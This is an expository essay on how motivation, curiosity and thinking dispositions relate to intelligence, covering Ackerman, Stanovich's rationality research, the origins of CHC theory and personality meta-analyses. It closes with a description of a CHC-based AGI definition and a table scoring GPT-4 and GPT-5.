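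The parents rated their children in the first or second grade, after the kindergarten tests, so they may have been describing an interest that early success in science had already encouraged. One of the questions asked about curiosity about science. Reasoning ability in kindergarten was almost unrelated to later science knowledge, which is odd if children learn by investing their reasoning ability. The knowledge test had only moderate reliability (0.60), which may partly explain the weak relation.

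### Does interest come first?

People often come to like what they are good at. If Nadia found history easy at school, she may have enjoyed it for that reason, and her ability would then explain both her interest and her knowledge. According to a report by ACT, an American testing organisation, people's beliefs about their abilities also influence which interests they develop. Scherrer and colleagues found some evidence that ability leads to interest. Pupils with higher fluid ability came to enjoy thinking more over the year, with a standardised effect of 0.22.

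They also found a larger effect in the other direction. Pupils who enjoyed thinking gained more in fluid ability (0.38). The openness-fluid-crystallized-intelligence model, a rival to PPIK, predicts both results. In this model, curious people seek out stimulating activities that improve their reasoning, and better reasoning helps them acquire knowledge. Success at hard problems also makes them more curious. Most earlier studies did not find that curiosity improves reasoning, so researchers need to replicate the result before using it to choose between the theories.

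Curiosity also seems to affect interest more than interest affects curiosity. Matthes, Scherrer and Preckel (2025), in *Need for Cognition Predicts Academic Interest Development*, assessed 922 German pupils four times between the fifth and seventh grades. Enjoyment of thinking predicted later interest in mathematics, German and English, but interest in these subjects did not increase later enjoyment of thinking. The effects were small (0.03 to 0.17) but remained after controlling for achievement and social background, which makes it less likely that interest is only a by-product of good marks.

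Schooling could also explain part of the link between engagement and knowledge. Suppose years of education correlated 0.5 with each of them. Education would produce a correlation of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) between them even if engagement had no effect on knowledge. If the observed correlation were 0.35, as in the meta-analysis, only 0.13 would remain after adjusting for education. Parents who keep many books at home could have a similar effect, as could genes that influence both curiosity and memory.

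*How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) found that each extra year of education raised test scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points. Some of the studies it pooled looked at pupils who had to stay in school longer because a government raised the leaving age, whether or not they liked learning. But education is also one way people invest. If Nadia goes to university because she loves history, her degree is part of how her interest led to knowledge, so adjusting for it would hide some of the effect of her interest. Adjusting for her parents' education avoids this problem, since their education came before her interest.

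Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be interested in history for 32 years, but short experiments provide some causal evidence. Koerber and Osterhaus cite research showing that people remember information better when they are curious, so curiosity can improve learning at least for a while. Much less is known about the steps between curiosity and learning. *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* notes that few studies have measured what curious people do, such as how often they look for new things to learn. In one study it describes, three-year-olds who sought out stimulation had higher fluid ability and read better at age 11.

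Interest and engagement probably increase knowledge, because people learn little about subjects they avoid and curiosity improves memory in experiments. The size of the long-term effect is much less certain. Some of the correlation between interest and knowledge probably comes from ability, schooling and family background. Longitudinal studies have found clearer effects for interest in particular subjects than for curiosity in general.

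### A cause of knowledge

If Ackerman is right, a person's score on a knowledge test (though not necessarily an AI system's) partly reflects past motivation. Nadia's history score depends on how well she reasons and on how she has spent her evenings since she was 18. A psychologist who gives her the test therefore measures some of the effects of her motivation without asking about it, but can't tell from the score how much her motivation contributed.

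PPIK still separates motivation from reasoning. Nadia, Daniel and Sam solve puzzles equally well, although Sam has never cared much for learning. Their motivation helps to explain what they know, but it isn't part of their reasoning ability. The two would be separate even if enjoyment of thinking improves fluid ability, as Scherrer and colleagues' results suggest. Similarly, running improves the lungs, but a doctor can measure how well they work without asking whether the patient enjoys running.

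## Stanovich's thinking dispositions

Ackerman looked at how motivation affects what people learn over decades. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, studied whether people use the reasoning ability they already have when they face a problem. This led him to criticize intelligence tests. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) argue that the tests leave out part of thinking itself, which they call rationality. Other critics often complain that the tests ignore motivation, empathy or social skills, but Stanovich and West think this complaint concedes too much, because it implies that the tests cover everything important about thinking.

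Stanovich and his colleagues call people rational if they choose the best means to their goals and hold beliefs that fit the evidence. They measure rationality mostly with problems like those Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous from the 1970s onwards, in which an answer that comes to mind easily is often wrong.

### The three-part model

Stanovich's model extends dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe Type 1 processes as rapid and autonomous. They produce a default response, as when you see "2 + 2" and think of 4 whether you want to or not. Type 2 processes rely heavily on working memory and allow people to think about hypothetical situations. They can replace the default response.

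Stanovich attributes Type 1 processing to an autonomous mind and divides Type 2 processing between an algorithmic mind and a reflective mind. All three belong to one brain but control different things. He explained in Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009) that he borrowed this use of "mind" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

The algorithmic mind suppresses the first response and works out a better one. This requires cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one. For example, to work out how you would get home if you missed the last train, you have to imagine missing it without believing that you have. The reflective mind controls whether any of this happens. In *Rationality and the reflective mind*, Stanovich describes its main function as detecting the need to interrupt autonomous processing and start a simulation.

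*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) treats the tendency to start decoupling as a disposition and the ability to sustain it as a cognitive capacity. Intelligence tests measure the capacity. Their instructions make the task clear, and their questions don't usually contain a tempting wrong answer, so people have little need to notice for themselves that they should think again. The capacity corresponds to maximal performance on a single problem, and the disposition to typical performance.

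Thinking dispositions are lasting differences in how the reflective mind works. They include how much information people collect before making up their minds, how long they think before answering, and whether the strength of their opinions matches the strength of the evidence.

### Three ways to reach the same wrong answer

Stanovich and his colleagues often use a problem about a medical test. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of the people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

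The correct answer is about 2 per cent, but the most common answer is 95 per cent. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 (5 per cent) also test positive, so only one of the roughly 51 people with a positive result is infected.

Suppose Ruth solves this easily after her statistics course, but three other people answer 95 per cent:

- Ben took the course too. He starts to imagine 1,000 people, loses track of which group he is taking 5 per cent of, and gives up. He lacks the ability to sustain the simulation.
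- Daniel, the mechanic, could follow the calculation without difficulty. But nobody has taught him that the rarity of a disease affects what a positive result means, so he lacks the relevant knowledge.
- Sam, who dislikes mental effort, knows the method and could carry it out. But 95 per cent comes to mind, feels right, and he moves on. He lacks the inclination to reconsider.

An examiner who saw only the answers couldn't tell Sam, Ben and Daniel apart. But if she told them 95 per cent was wrong and gave them more time, Sam would probably solve the problem. Ben might need pencil and paper, and Daniel would need a lesson. By Carroll's definition, Sam has the ability, because he can solve the problem under favourable conditions.

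A simpler problem comes closer to isolating Sam's kind of mistake. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5p. Many people say 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. Stanovich and West cite Shane Frederick, who found in 2005 that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, although they could certainly have checked the sum.

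In other cases the three causes are harder to separate. If Sam had practised more problems about rare diseases, 95 per cent might have looked suspicious at once, so knowledge affects whether people notice that they should reconsider. A right answer also doesn't prove that someone reconsidered. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) that statistical information interfered when more able people tried to judge by their beliefs alone. For these people, probabilities may be more intuitive than stereotypes. Ruth may therefore get the virus problem right on her first response, without reconsidering.

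### Actively open-minded thinking

The disposition Stanovich's group has studied most is actively open-minded thinking, a concept from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. People who think this way consider alternative opinions, take account of evidence against their beliefs, postpone conclusions when the evidence is unclear, and reflect before deciding. The group measures it with a questionnaire on which people rate from 1 to 6 how much they agree with each statement. Agreeing that "a person should always consider new information" raises the score, while agreeing that "changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers it.

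This differs from Ackerman's typical intellectual engagement, because someone may read constantly and love difficult puzzles but never change an opinion. Stanovich's group removed questions about enjoying puzzles from its scale because they had more to do with need for cognition than with open-mindedness. It added questions about what Stanovich calls the master rationality motive, the desire to act for good reasons. So at least part of open-mindedness, as the group measures it, is a motive in the ordinary sense.

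A 2007 version of the questionnaire had 41 items, and a later one had 30. Stanovich and Toplak then found a fault in some questions they had used since 1999. These questions asked whether people should revise their "beliefs" in response to evidence. Stanovich and Toplak had become suspicious when other researchers, using short scales made up largely of such questions, reported correlations of about −0.6 or −0.7 between open-mindedness and religiosity. Stanovich and Toplak's own longer scales usually gave −0.25 to −0.40.

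Stanovich and Toplak concluded that religious and secular people interpreted the word "belief" differently. A religious person may think of God, while a secular person may think of something as trivial as preferring Pepsi to Coke, and can easily promise to be flexible about it. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the scale's correlation with religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they may have missed the problem because everyone who wrote the questions was secular.

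Their new scale has 13 items and avoids the word. They estimate its reliability at 0.84, but they based this estimate on answers to 12 items from the older scale, several of which they have since reworded. The revision removes one source of bias, but the scale still relies on people to describe their own thinking, and someone who never reconsiders anything may sincerely believe that he does.

### What dispositions predict beyond ability

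In 2016 Stanovich, West and Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART). Its 20 subtests cover topics such as probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence and financial literacy. It also includes four questionnaires about thinking dispositions, one of which is the 30-item scale of open-mindedness. The questionnaires don't count towards the score, because more of a disposition isn't always better. For example, a person who reconsidered every decision would never get anything done.

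Open-mindedness correlated with scores on all 20 subtests, and it improved the prediction of scores on 17 of them after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. This is good evidence that the disposition matters for many kinds of reasoning, but the number of subtests doesn't indicate how much it matters.

The added contribution of thinking dispositions seems small. In a 2008 study by West, Toplak and Stanovich, they explained 3 per cent of the variance in rational thinking beyond that explained by scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) reports this figure in its review of earlier research.

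Stanovich's group got a similar result when it gave 346 university students a set of reasoning problems. Two subtests from a Wechsler scale explained 17.3 per cent of the variance in scores. Tests of working memory, inhibition and task switching added 5.6 per cent, and questionnaires about dispositions added only 2.1 per cent. But the bat-and-ball problem and two others like it then added 11.2 per cent.

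These three problems test whether people override a tempting answer, whereas a questionnaire measures only whether they say they approve of doing so. The difference between 2.1 and 11.2 per cent therefore suggests that questionnaires miss much of the disposition. But the three problems are also short reasoning problems with numbers, like many of the problems they were used to predict performance on. Some of the 11.2 per cent therefore probably reflects skill with numbers rather than a readiness to think again.

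Open-mindedness correlates more strongly with superstition, at between −0.39 and −0.59 in the group's recent samples. But those correlations don't control for ability, and both traits were measured by questionnaire.

### Myside bias

People show myside bias when they seek or judge evidence in a way that favours opinions they already hold. Stanovich and West report that this bias is virtually independent of intelligence among university students.

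In one of their experiments, students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought that the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent thought that Germany should ban it, though some may just have been reluctant to decide policy for another country. The difference was as large among students in the top half for cognitive ability as among those in the bottom half. The researchers also examined 15 issues on which students' opinions tended to suit their own habits or politics. For example, smokers were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Abler students did not show less bias on any of the 15.

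University students vary less in ability than the whole population, which makes correlations with ability smaller. But this shouldn't reduce a substantial correlation to zero, and the correlation was zero in several of the group's studies.

Actively open-minded thinking doesn't predict myside bias either. This is more awkward for Stanovich, because avoiding the bias is close to the definition of open-mindedness, and he and Toplak call the result "disconcerting". They suggest that people find it much harder to be detached about their convictions. Someone told that roses on another planet are always brown would accept it without argument, but would resist being told that left-handed people there are morally inferior. Baron similarly suggests that people can sincerely endorse open-mindedness and practise it on most subjects, but fail to practise it on subjects where they are strongly committed.

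People who show strong myside bias on one issue do not usually show it on others, whereas some opinions reliably produce more of it than others. The bias may therefore depend more on the opinion than on the person, in which case it isn't much of a disposition. It may also sometimes be rational, because someone with good grounds for an opinion has reason to be suspicious of a single report that contradicts it.

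### Do rationality tests just measure intelligence?

Most of the tasks in the CART have right answers, and people who do well on intelligence tests tend to get them right. Stuart Ritchie's *Book Review* of *The Rationality Quotient*, the book that introduced the CART, disputes the idea that the CART measures "what intelligence tests miss". It cites a table in the book showing that total CART scores correlated 0.695 with a short ability test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist, so each accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in the other. Ritchie expected the share to be larger with a fuller intelligence test and a correction for measurement error.

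Stanovich and West had earlier emphasised much lower correlations, of about 0.20 to 0.35, between intelligence and individual reasoning tasks. The two sets of figures are compatible. If each of 20 subtests correlates 0.30 with ability and 0.15 with each of the others, their total correlates with ability at (20 × 0.30) ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15), or 0.68. The total's correlation is higher because adding the subtests together accumulates what they share, as in Wechsler's scales. The low correlations for single tasks were therefore weak evidence that rationality as a whole is independent of intelligence.

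Burgoyne and colleagues studied the question in 331 adults in Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college. The participants took ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention, and four tests of rationality. In one of the rationality tests, people read about Linda, who resembles a stereotypical feminist activist, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

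Burgoyne and colleagues used factor analysis to correct for measurement error, and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and rationality. A model in which the two were identical fitted the results much worse. The rationality tests also still correlated with each other after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence. They concluded that rationality and intelligence are strongly related but distinct, which supports Stanovich more than Ritchie.

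Their rationality factor was narrow, though. It accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in problems like Linda's, but only 11 per cent in a test of how people check whether a rule is true. It may have mostly reflected skill with probability. They also left out the fourth test, which had problems very similar to the one about the virus. People who did better on the other tests tended to give answers further from the correct one on this test. In one problem, the tempting answer was 99.5 per cent and the correct one was 67. Perhaps abler people understood the question well enough to be tempted, while others guessed something like 50, which was closer to the correct answer.

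Burgoyne and colleagues found that attention control, the ability to pursue a goal despite distractions and automatic responses, explained part of the link between fluid intelligence and rationality. Some people who seem unwilling to override a first response may therefore be less able to do so. The study did not measure thinking dispositions, so it couldn't show that they were the common factor in the rationality tests.

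Timothy Bates, who also ran the experiments on effort and test scores, makes the broadest version of the objection. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that Bates's research with twins found rationality to be very closely tied to general intelligence. On this interpretation, a test of irrationality may be just another measure of low intelligence. But two traits can be distinct even if the same genes influence both, as with arm length and leg length.

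Stanovich's side can reply that a strong correlation still leaves many exceptions. If ability and CART scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.695, about one in six people whose ability is one standard deviation above average will score below average on the CART. Measurement error would explain some of these cases, but probably not all.

A better reply is that the correlation depends on whether people are warned to be careful. When the instructions tell people to ignore what they believe and judge only whether an argument is logical, people with higher ability do better. Without such a warning, ability often makes little difference. It also makes little difference to several well-known biases when each person sees only one version of a problem, as in the experiment with the cars. People who see both versions can notice that the two should be treated alike. The three-part model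 predicts this pattern, because a warning replaces the reflective mind's part in the task, so performance depends only on the algorithmic mind. The pattern also suggests that a long test of reasoning will correlate with ability more than rational behaviour in daily life does, because anyone taking such a test is on guard.

So the critics are right that the CART is largely a test of ability. This doesn't show that dispositions are a form of ability, because the questionnaires that measure them are not part of the score. In an interview with Hale (2016), Stanovich said that the CART proved a comprehensive test of rational thinking was possible, but that it would need more work to become a standardised measure.

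### Baron and Perkins on the scope of intelligence

Baron agreed with Stanovich that good thinking requires suitable dispositions as well as ability, but he used the word "intelligence" more broadly, counting both as components of it in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1985). David Perkins, an educational psychologist at Harvard, also broadened the concept to include good thinking habits that people can learn. He had earlier found that more intelligent people thought of more arguments about an issue, but that intelligence was much less related to how many arguments they thought of against their own side.

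Baron and Perkins would therefore say that Sam is less intelligent than Ruth in one respect, even if he matches her on every reasoning test. Stanovich would say that they are equally intelligent but that Sam is less rational. They could all agree about why Sam got the virus problem wrong and how to help him, so this part of the disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" should cover.

According to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work on the CART, Stanovich and West want a separate test of rationality, not a broader IQ test. They object that many psychologists define intelligence as adapting well or making good decisions but measure it with tests that include no decisions, which leads people to assume that a high IQ means good judgement. Wechsler's critics had found the same mismatch between definition and test. Stanovich removes it by narrowing the definition of intelligence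 to what the tests measure and using another name for the rest.

*Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) separates the two concepts because they have different places in the model of the mind. This argument is stronger than one based on correlations, because two things can correlate highly and still be different. But it depends on the model being right, so a psychologist who doubts that the reflective and algorithmic minds are separate has less reason to accept it.

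### Thin and broad rationality

Stanovich also distinguishes between thin and broad rationality. Thin rationality takes a person's goals as given and concerns only how well the person pursues them. Broad rationality also concerns whether the goals are worth having. A smoker who wants a cigarette and knows where to buy one cheaply is rational in the thin sense. If she also wishes she didn't want to smoke, and asks herself which desire to act on, she is being rational in the broad sense.

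Evaluating a goal uses some of the same mental processes as solving the virus problem. In Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich explains that people have to imagine having different goals in order to criticise their current ones. The smoker, for example, has to imagine life without the craving while she still has it.

The CART covers thin rationality and whether people's beliefs fit the evidence. *Notes on the rationality quotient* (Scattered Thoughts, 2017) mentions a subtest on temporal discounting, which is valuing a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. This subtest comes closest to judging goals, but even here the usual objection to impatience is that people give up a larger benefit that they also want.

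Stanovich and his colleagues have sometimes defined rational thinking as including the choice of appropriate goals, but their test, the CART, does not assess that choice. A careful swindler could do very well on it. So could someone who did nothing all day and wanted nothing, provided that he was willing to take the test, because he could work out who has the virus without having any goals of his own.

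## Why Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory contains no motivational factor

Stanovich used "intelligence" to mean what intelligence tests measure. Most of the major tests now follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which covers reasoning, knowledge, memory, perception and speed but has no factor for interest, drive or persistence. McGrew quotes Cattell as writing in 1987 that IQ typically accounts for only half the variance in school grades, and that measures of personality and motivation can account for much of the rest. CHC theory lacks a motivational factor because of how researchers built it, not because all its founders thought motivation unimportant.

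### From 460 datasets to a standard map

In *Human Cognitive Abilities*, Carroll (1993) reanalysed more than 460 datasets that other researchers had collected over some seventy years. He chose nearly all of them in 1985. He wanted to classify cognitive abilities, so he looked for studies that had tested them, in areas such as language, reasoning, memory, perception and mental speed.

Carroll factored the correlations between tests to get narrow abilities. These abilities correlated with one another, so he factored those correlations to get broad abilities, then repeated the step to get *g*. Finally, he divided each test's variance between the levels. A vocabulary test, for example, would have one loading on *g*, another on acquired knowledge and a third on knowledge of words.

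Horn had meanwhile extended Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence into a longer list of broad abilities, without a *g* above them. In March 1986 he and Carroll met the test author Richard Woodcock in Dallas. According to McGrew, that meeting led to the revised Woodcock–Johnson battery, the first individually administered test organised around Cattell and Horn's broad abilities. Carroll's survey then independently supported Cattell and Horn's model, because it identified much the same broad abilities. In 1997 McGrew combined the two lists into one framework for interpreting tests, and the manual of the next Woodcock–Johnson edition contained the first published definition of CHC theory.

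Critics called this circular, because the test authors designed the tests to fit the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew accepts that the criticism had some merit early on but thinks it is now out of date. He cites an analysis of 66 tests from six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of all but one test. This is good evidence that cognitive tests group together roughly as the theory predicts, but it doesn't tell us what the theory leaves out, because all six batteries were intelligence tests.

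### What a factor analysis can find

A factor analysis can find only factors that its measures reflect, and usually needs several measures of the same thing to find a separate factor for it. For example, when Carroll analysed 29 Woodcock–Johnson tests, he found a weak "language" factor that only one test, of writing speed, measured well. In May 2003, he and McGrew analysed 46 tests from the next edition, taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. McGrew's later analysis of the same data found a clear factor for reading and writing, because this battery had more tests of spelling, reading and editing.

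The same would happen with persistence. If we add a persistence questionnaire with a *g* loading of 0.2 to the four invented tests, whose loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it should correlate with them at 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12. One factor still explains every correlation, so the analysis yields only *g*. The questionnaire looks like a very bad intelligence test because *g* accounts for only 4 per cent of its variance.

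Suppose the analyst then adds teachers' ratings of persistence, which also have a loading of 0.2 but correlate 0.60 with the questionnaire. The two loadings predict a correlation of only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. To explain the other 0.56, the analyst needs a second factor and would probably call it persistence. This factor appears because the analyst added a second measure of persistence, even though the people in the sample are no more persistent than before.

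CHC theory has no motivational factor because of the choice of tests. Carroll could not have discovered that motivation was unimportant by analysing scores on vocabulary, puzzle and digit-recall tests, however many datasets he used.

Researchers who included other kinds of measures did find other factors. Webb found *w* when he analysed ratings of character, and Alexander found X and Z when he included school marks. Philip Vernon, a British psychologist who mapped educational abilities, also had an "X" factor, which *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability* describes as a placeholder for personality traits and interests.

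Finding a factor for motivation wouldn't make it an ability. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, gave 299 Spanish students nine ability tests and questionnaires about personality and psychological symptoms. When the researchers analysed all the measures together, cognitive ability still formed a separate factor from emotional distress, agreeableness and introversion. This might partly reflect the form of the measures, since ability tests have right answers while the questionnaires asked people to describe themselves. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, warn that conclusions about how personality and ability are related often depend as much on such differences in method as on the traits.

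### Was the choice of tests reasonable?

Carroll had a principled reason to leave motivation out, because he defined ability as what people can do under favourable conditions. There was also a division of labour. As the Personality Project explains, psychologists applied the same statistical methods to questionnaires about what people are usually like. This gave them a separate map of personality, now usually the Big Five traits. Persistence and hard work belong there under conscientiousness, and curiosity under openness to experience. (Neither trait covers everything in conation, such as Ruth's reasons for choosing statistics.)

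Two maps make sense if the traits on one are mostly unrelated to the traits on the other. If hard-working people nearly always reasoned well, for example, separating hard work from reasoning would be misleading. Two recent meta-analyses measured how strongly the traits are related.

Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined results from 162,636 people. Of the Big Five traits, openness had the strongest correlation with intelligence (0.20), followed by neuroticism (−0.09). Openness was more closely related to crystallized than to fluid intelligence. The narrower traits within the Big Five together explained more than twice as much variance in intelligence as the five broad traits.

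The larger study, Stanek and Ones's *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), reports 3,543 meta-analyses covering 79 personality traits and 97 cognitive abilities. Their search, described in their book *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), took more than five years and included military research, test manuals and requests to the researchers behind 673 studies that had measured both personality and cognitive ability without reporting how they were related. The final database had 1,325 studies with over two million people in more than 50 countries.

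The meta-analysis averaged the correlations, giving more weight to larger samples, and then corrected for unreliable measures. The correction raised the correlation between openness and general ability from 0.21 to 0.26. The corrected figure estimates how closely the traits themselves are related, but a researcher using ordinary questionnaires and tests should expect a correlation of about 0.21.

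The table gives corrected correlations from Stanek and Ones's *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023). The middle column, from *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, leaves out a very large 1960 survey of American high school students.

| Trait | General ability | General ability, without Project Talent | Fluid ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
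| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Need for cognition | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Achievement striving | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Persistence | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Energy and activity | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

Conscientiousness as a whole is practically unrelated to general ability, and so are persistence and the desire to achieve. People who enjoy ideas do tend to score higher, but even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance. (The 0.03 for persistence and fluid ability comes from just 536 people, so it is very imprecise.)

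Industriousness seems to be an exception, but Project Talent supplied 92 per cent of the people used to calculate its correlation of 0.32 with ability. Without Project Talent, the correlation falls to 0.13 and varies greatly between studies. Stanek and Ones estimate that the middle 80 per cent of true correlations lie between −0.11 and 0.36. It isn't obvious which average is better. Project Talent was nationally representative, whereas many psychological studies recruit university students, among whom correlations with ability tend to be lower. But Project Talent used a single questionnaire from 1960, which is a weak basis for a general conclusion about hard work.

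The slightly negative correlation between conscientiousness and fluid ability comes mainly from order (planning and tidiness), which correlates −0.32 with fluid ability. One explanation in *Of Anchors & Sails* is that people who reason quickly can cope with disorder, so they have less need to be organised.

Stanek and Ones conclude in *Of Anchors & Sails* that personality and cognitive ability "are not independent domains". They found 347 correlations of at least 0.20 between abilities and traits other than openness, but this is only about a tenth of the number of meta-analyses they ran. Several of their main examples, including industriousness, activity and compassion, depend heavily on data from Project Talent. Without those data, the correlation between compassion and general ability drops from 0.26 to −0.01.

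Their study also covers motivation only in part, because it leaves out measures of self-efficacy, values and attitudes and uses only self-reports. The perseverance ratings by Webb's prefects were more closely related to *g* than these questionnaires are, perhaps because observers notice things that people don't report about themselves, or because the prefects assumed that clever students were also determined.

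### What the correlations say about separateness

Conscientiousness correlates only 0.01 or 0.04 with general ability, which is a good statistical reason to classify it outside a hierarchy with *g* at the top. Adding it to CHC theory would be like adding a fifth test with a loading of almost zero to the four invented ones.

When ability and conscientiousness both predict an outcome, a psychologist who measures only ability misses more if the two are weakly correlated. Suppose ability correlates 0.5 with school grades and conscientiousness correlates 0.3 with them. If ability and conscientiousness are uncorrelated, ability explains 25 per cent of the variance in grades and conscientiousness adds another 9 percentage points. If they correlate at 0.5, conscientiousness adds only 0.3 points, because the ability score already contains most of the same information about grades.

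Weak correlations also don't refute Wechsler. Reasoning and persistence could both be essential to acting intelligently even if they are unrelated across people, just as a field's area depends on both its length and its width even if the two are unrelated across fields. Correlations can't settle whether the word "intelligence" should refer to the whole or to one of its components.

Moderate correlations also do not show that two traits are the same. Interest in ideas might correlate with ability because curious people learn more, because people enjoy what they do well, or because the questionnaire partly measures ability. Carroll thought that the mental processes behind two uncorrelated measures were probably different, but he was much more cautious about concluding that the processes behind correlated measures were the same.

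*Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of Carroll's datasets with newer methods. It concluded that he had probably extracted too many broad factors in most of them, and that almost all the broad factors provided little information beyond *g*. CHC theory includes such broad abilities but leaves out persistence, because persistence isn't an ability in Carroll's sense. If the reanalysis is right, a good measure of persistence would add more information to *g* than most of the broad abilities do, so a lack of information can't be the reason the theory leaves it out.

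### McGrew's wider model

McGrew has done as much as anyone to establish CHC theory and later helped write a definition of AGI based on it, but he doesn't regard the theory as a complete account of how people learn. His cognitive-affective-motivation model, published in 2022, puts motivation and self-regulation beside the CHC abilities, within what he calls "intellectual functioning". According to MindHub's *Beyond IQ*, the model grew out of an unpublished 2004 paper that built on Snow's concept of aptitude.

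The model has four parts. McGrew calls the first three "dispositions, drivers and directors":

- Dispositions are personality traits, chiefly openness and conscientiousness, which influence learning from a distance.
- Drivers are the motives that get someone started. They include goals, interests, enjoyment of the work and beliefs about one's own competence, and they often differ from subject to subject.
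- Directors keep the work on course after the person has committed to it. Educational psychologists call this self-regulated learning, and McGrew treats it as much the same in every subject.
- CHC abilities do the cognitive work. Some, such as fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, are what people invest in learning. Others, such as general knowledge, literacy and mathematical knowledge, are what they get from it.

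Ruth's drivers lead her to enrol in statistics, and her directors then affect how much of her reasoning ability and working memory she applies to it. By the end of term she has more mathematical knowledge, which a CHC test can measure. McGrew's model therefore places motivation between two groups of CHC abilities, those she uses to learn and the knowledge she gains. CHC theory has no factor for motivation, but some of its factors are partly a product of motivation, as Ackerman also argued.

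McGrew cites two meta-analyses of school programmes. Those meant to increase motivation had an average effect of 0.49 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 69th percentile, and those that taught self-regulation averaged 0.69. But the outcomes included motivation itself as well as achievement, so students did not necessarily learn that much more. Even a large effect on learning would show that motivation helps people learn, which Carroll could have accepted without changing his theory.

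McGrew also stresses how widely achievement varies among students with the same IQ. If IQ and achievement correlate at 0.68, students with an IQ of 75 should average about 83 in achievement. Two-thirds of them should score between 72 and 94, and about one in sixteen should reach 100, the average for all students. McGrew first made this argument in 2004 with Jeffrey Evans, in a report on American students with disabilities. They wanted to stop schools from using a low IQ as an excuse to expect less of a student.

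The argument works well against low expectations, but it has the same weakness as Wechsler's argument from unexplained variance when used as evidence for motivation. Students with equal IQs also differ in achievement because of good teaching, specific abilities and measurement error. McGrew has more direct support from large studies in which adding measures of motivation and personality to cognitive tests improved predictions of school achievement.

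He calls the whole model "clearly speculative" and says researchers still need to test it. He also declares a possible conflict of interest, because he is a paid consultant to the Brazilian institute that developed the list of social and emotional traits linking personality to motivation in the model.

McGrew does not propose a motivational factor for CHC theory itself. He keeps Snow's distinction between abilities and aptitudes, and counts motives among the aptitudes. There is also the practical obstacle that psychologists have no agreed classification of motives comparable to Carroll's classification of abilities. McGrew, like Snow, complains about the confusion of names, which he calls a "jingle-jangle jungle". For now, he gives school psychologists a set of questions to ask about a student's motivation, and suggests that they spend less time on full IQ tests and measure only the abilities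 relevant to the student's difficulty.

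## What AGI definitions based on human cognitive abilities include and omit

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) bases a test for AI on CHC theory, which psychologists developed to describe human abilities. It defines AGI as AI that can at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of mental tasks a system can do and how well it does each of them. The paper starts from human abilities because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, whose own model of learning includes motivation alongside the CHC abilities.

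### Ten domains and a hundred points

Hendrycks and colleagues divided general intelligence into ten domains, adapted from CHC theory's broad abilities, and gave each domain 10 per cent of the total score. The table shows a typical task from each domain and the points two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
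| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete an abstract pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
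| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond at once to a blue flash | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

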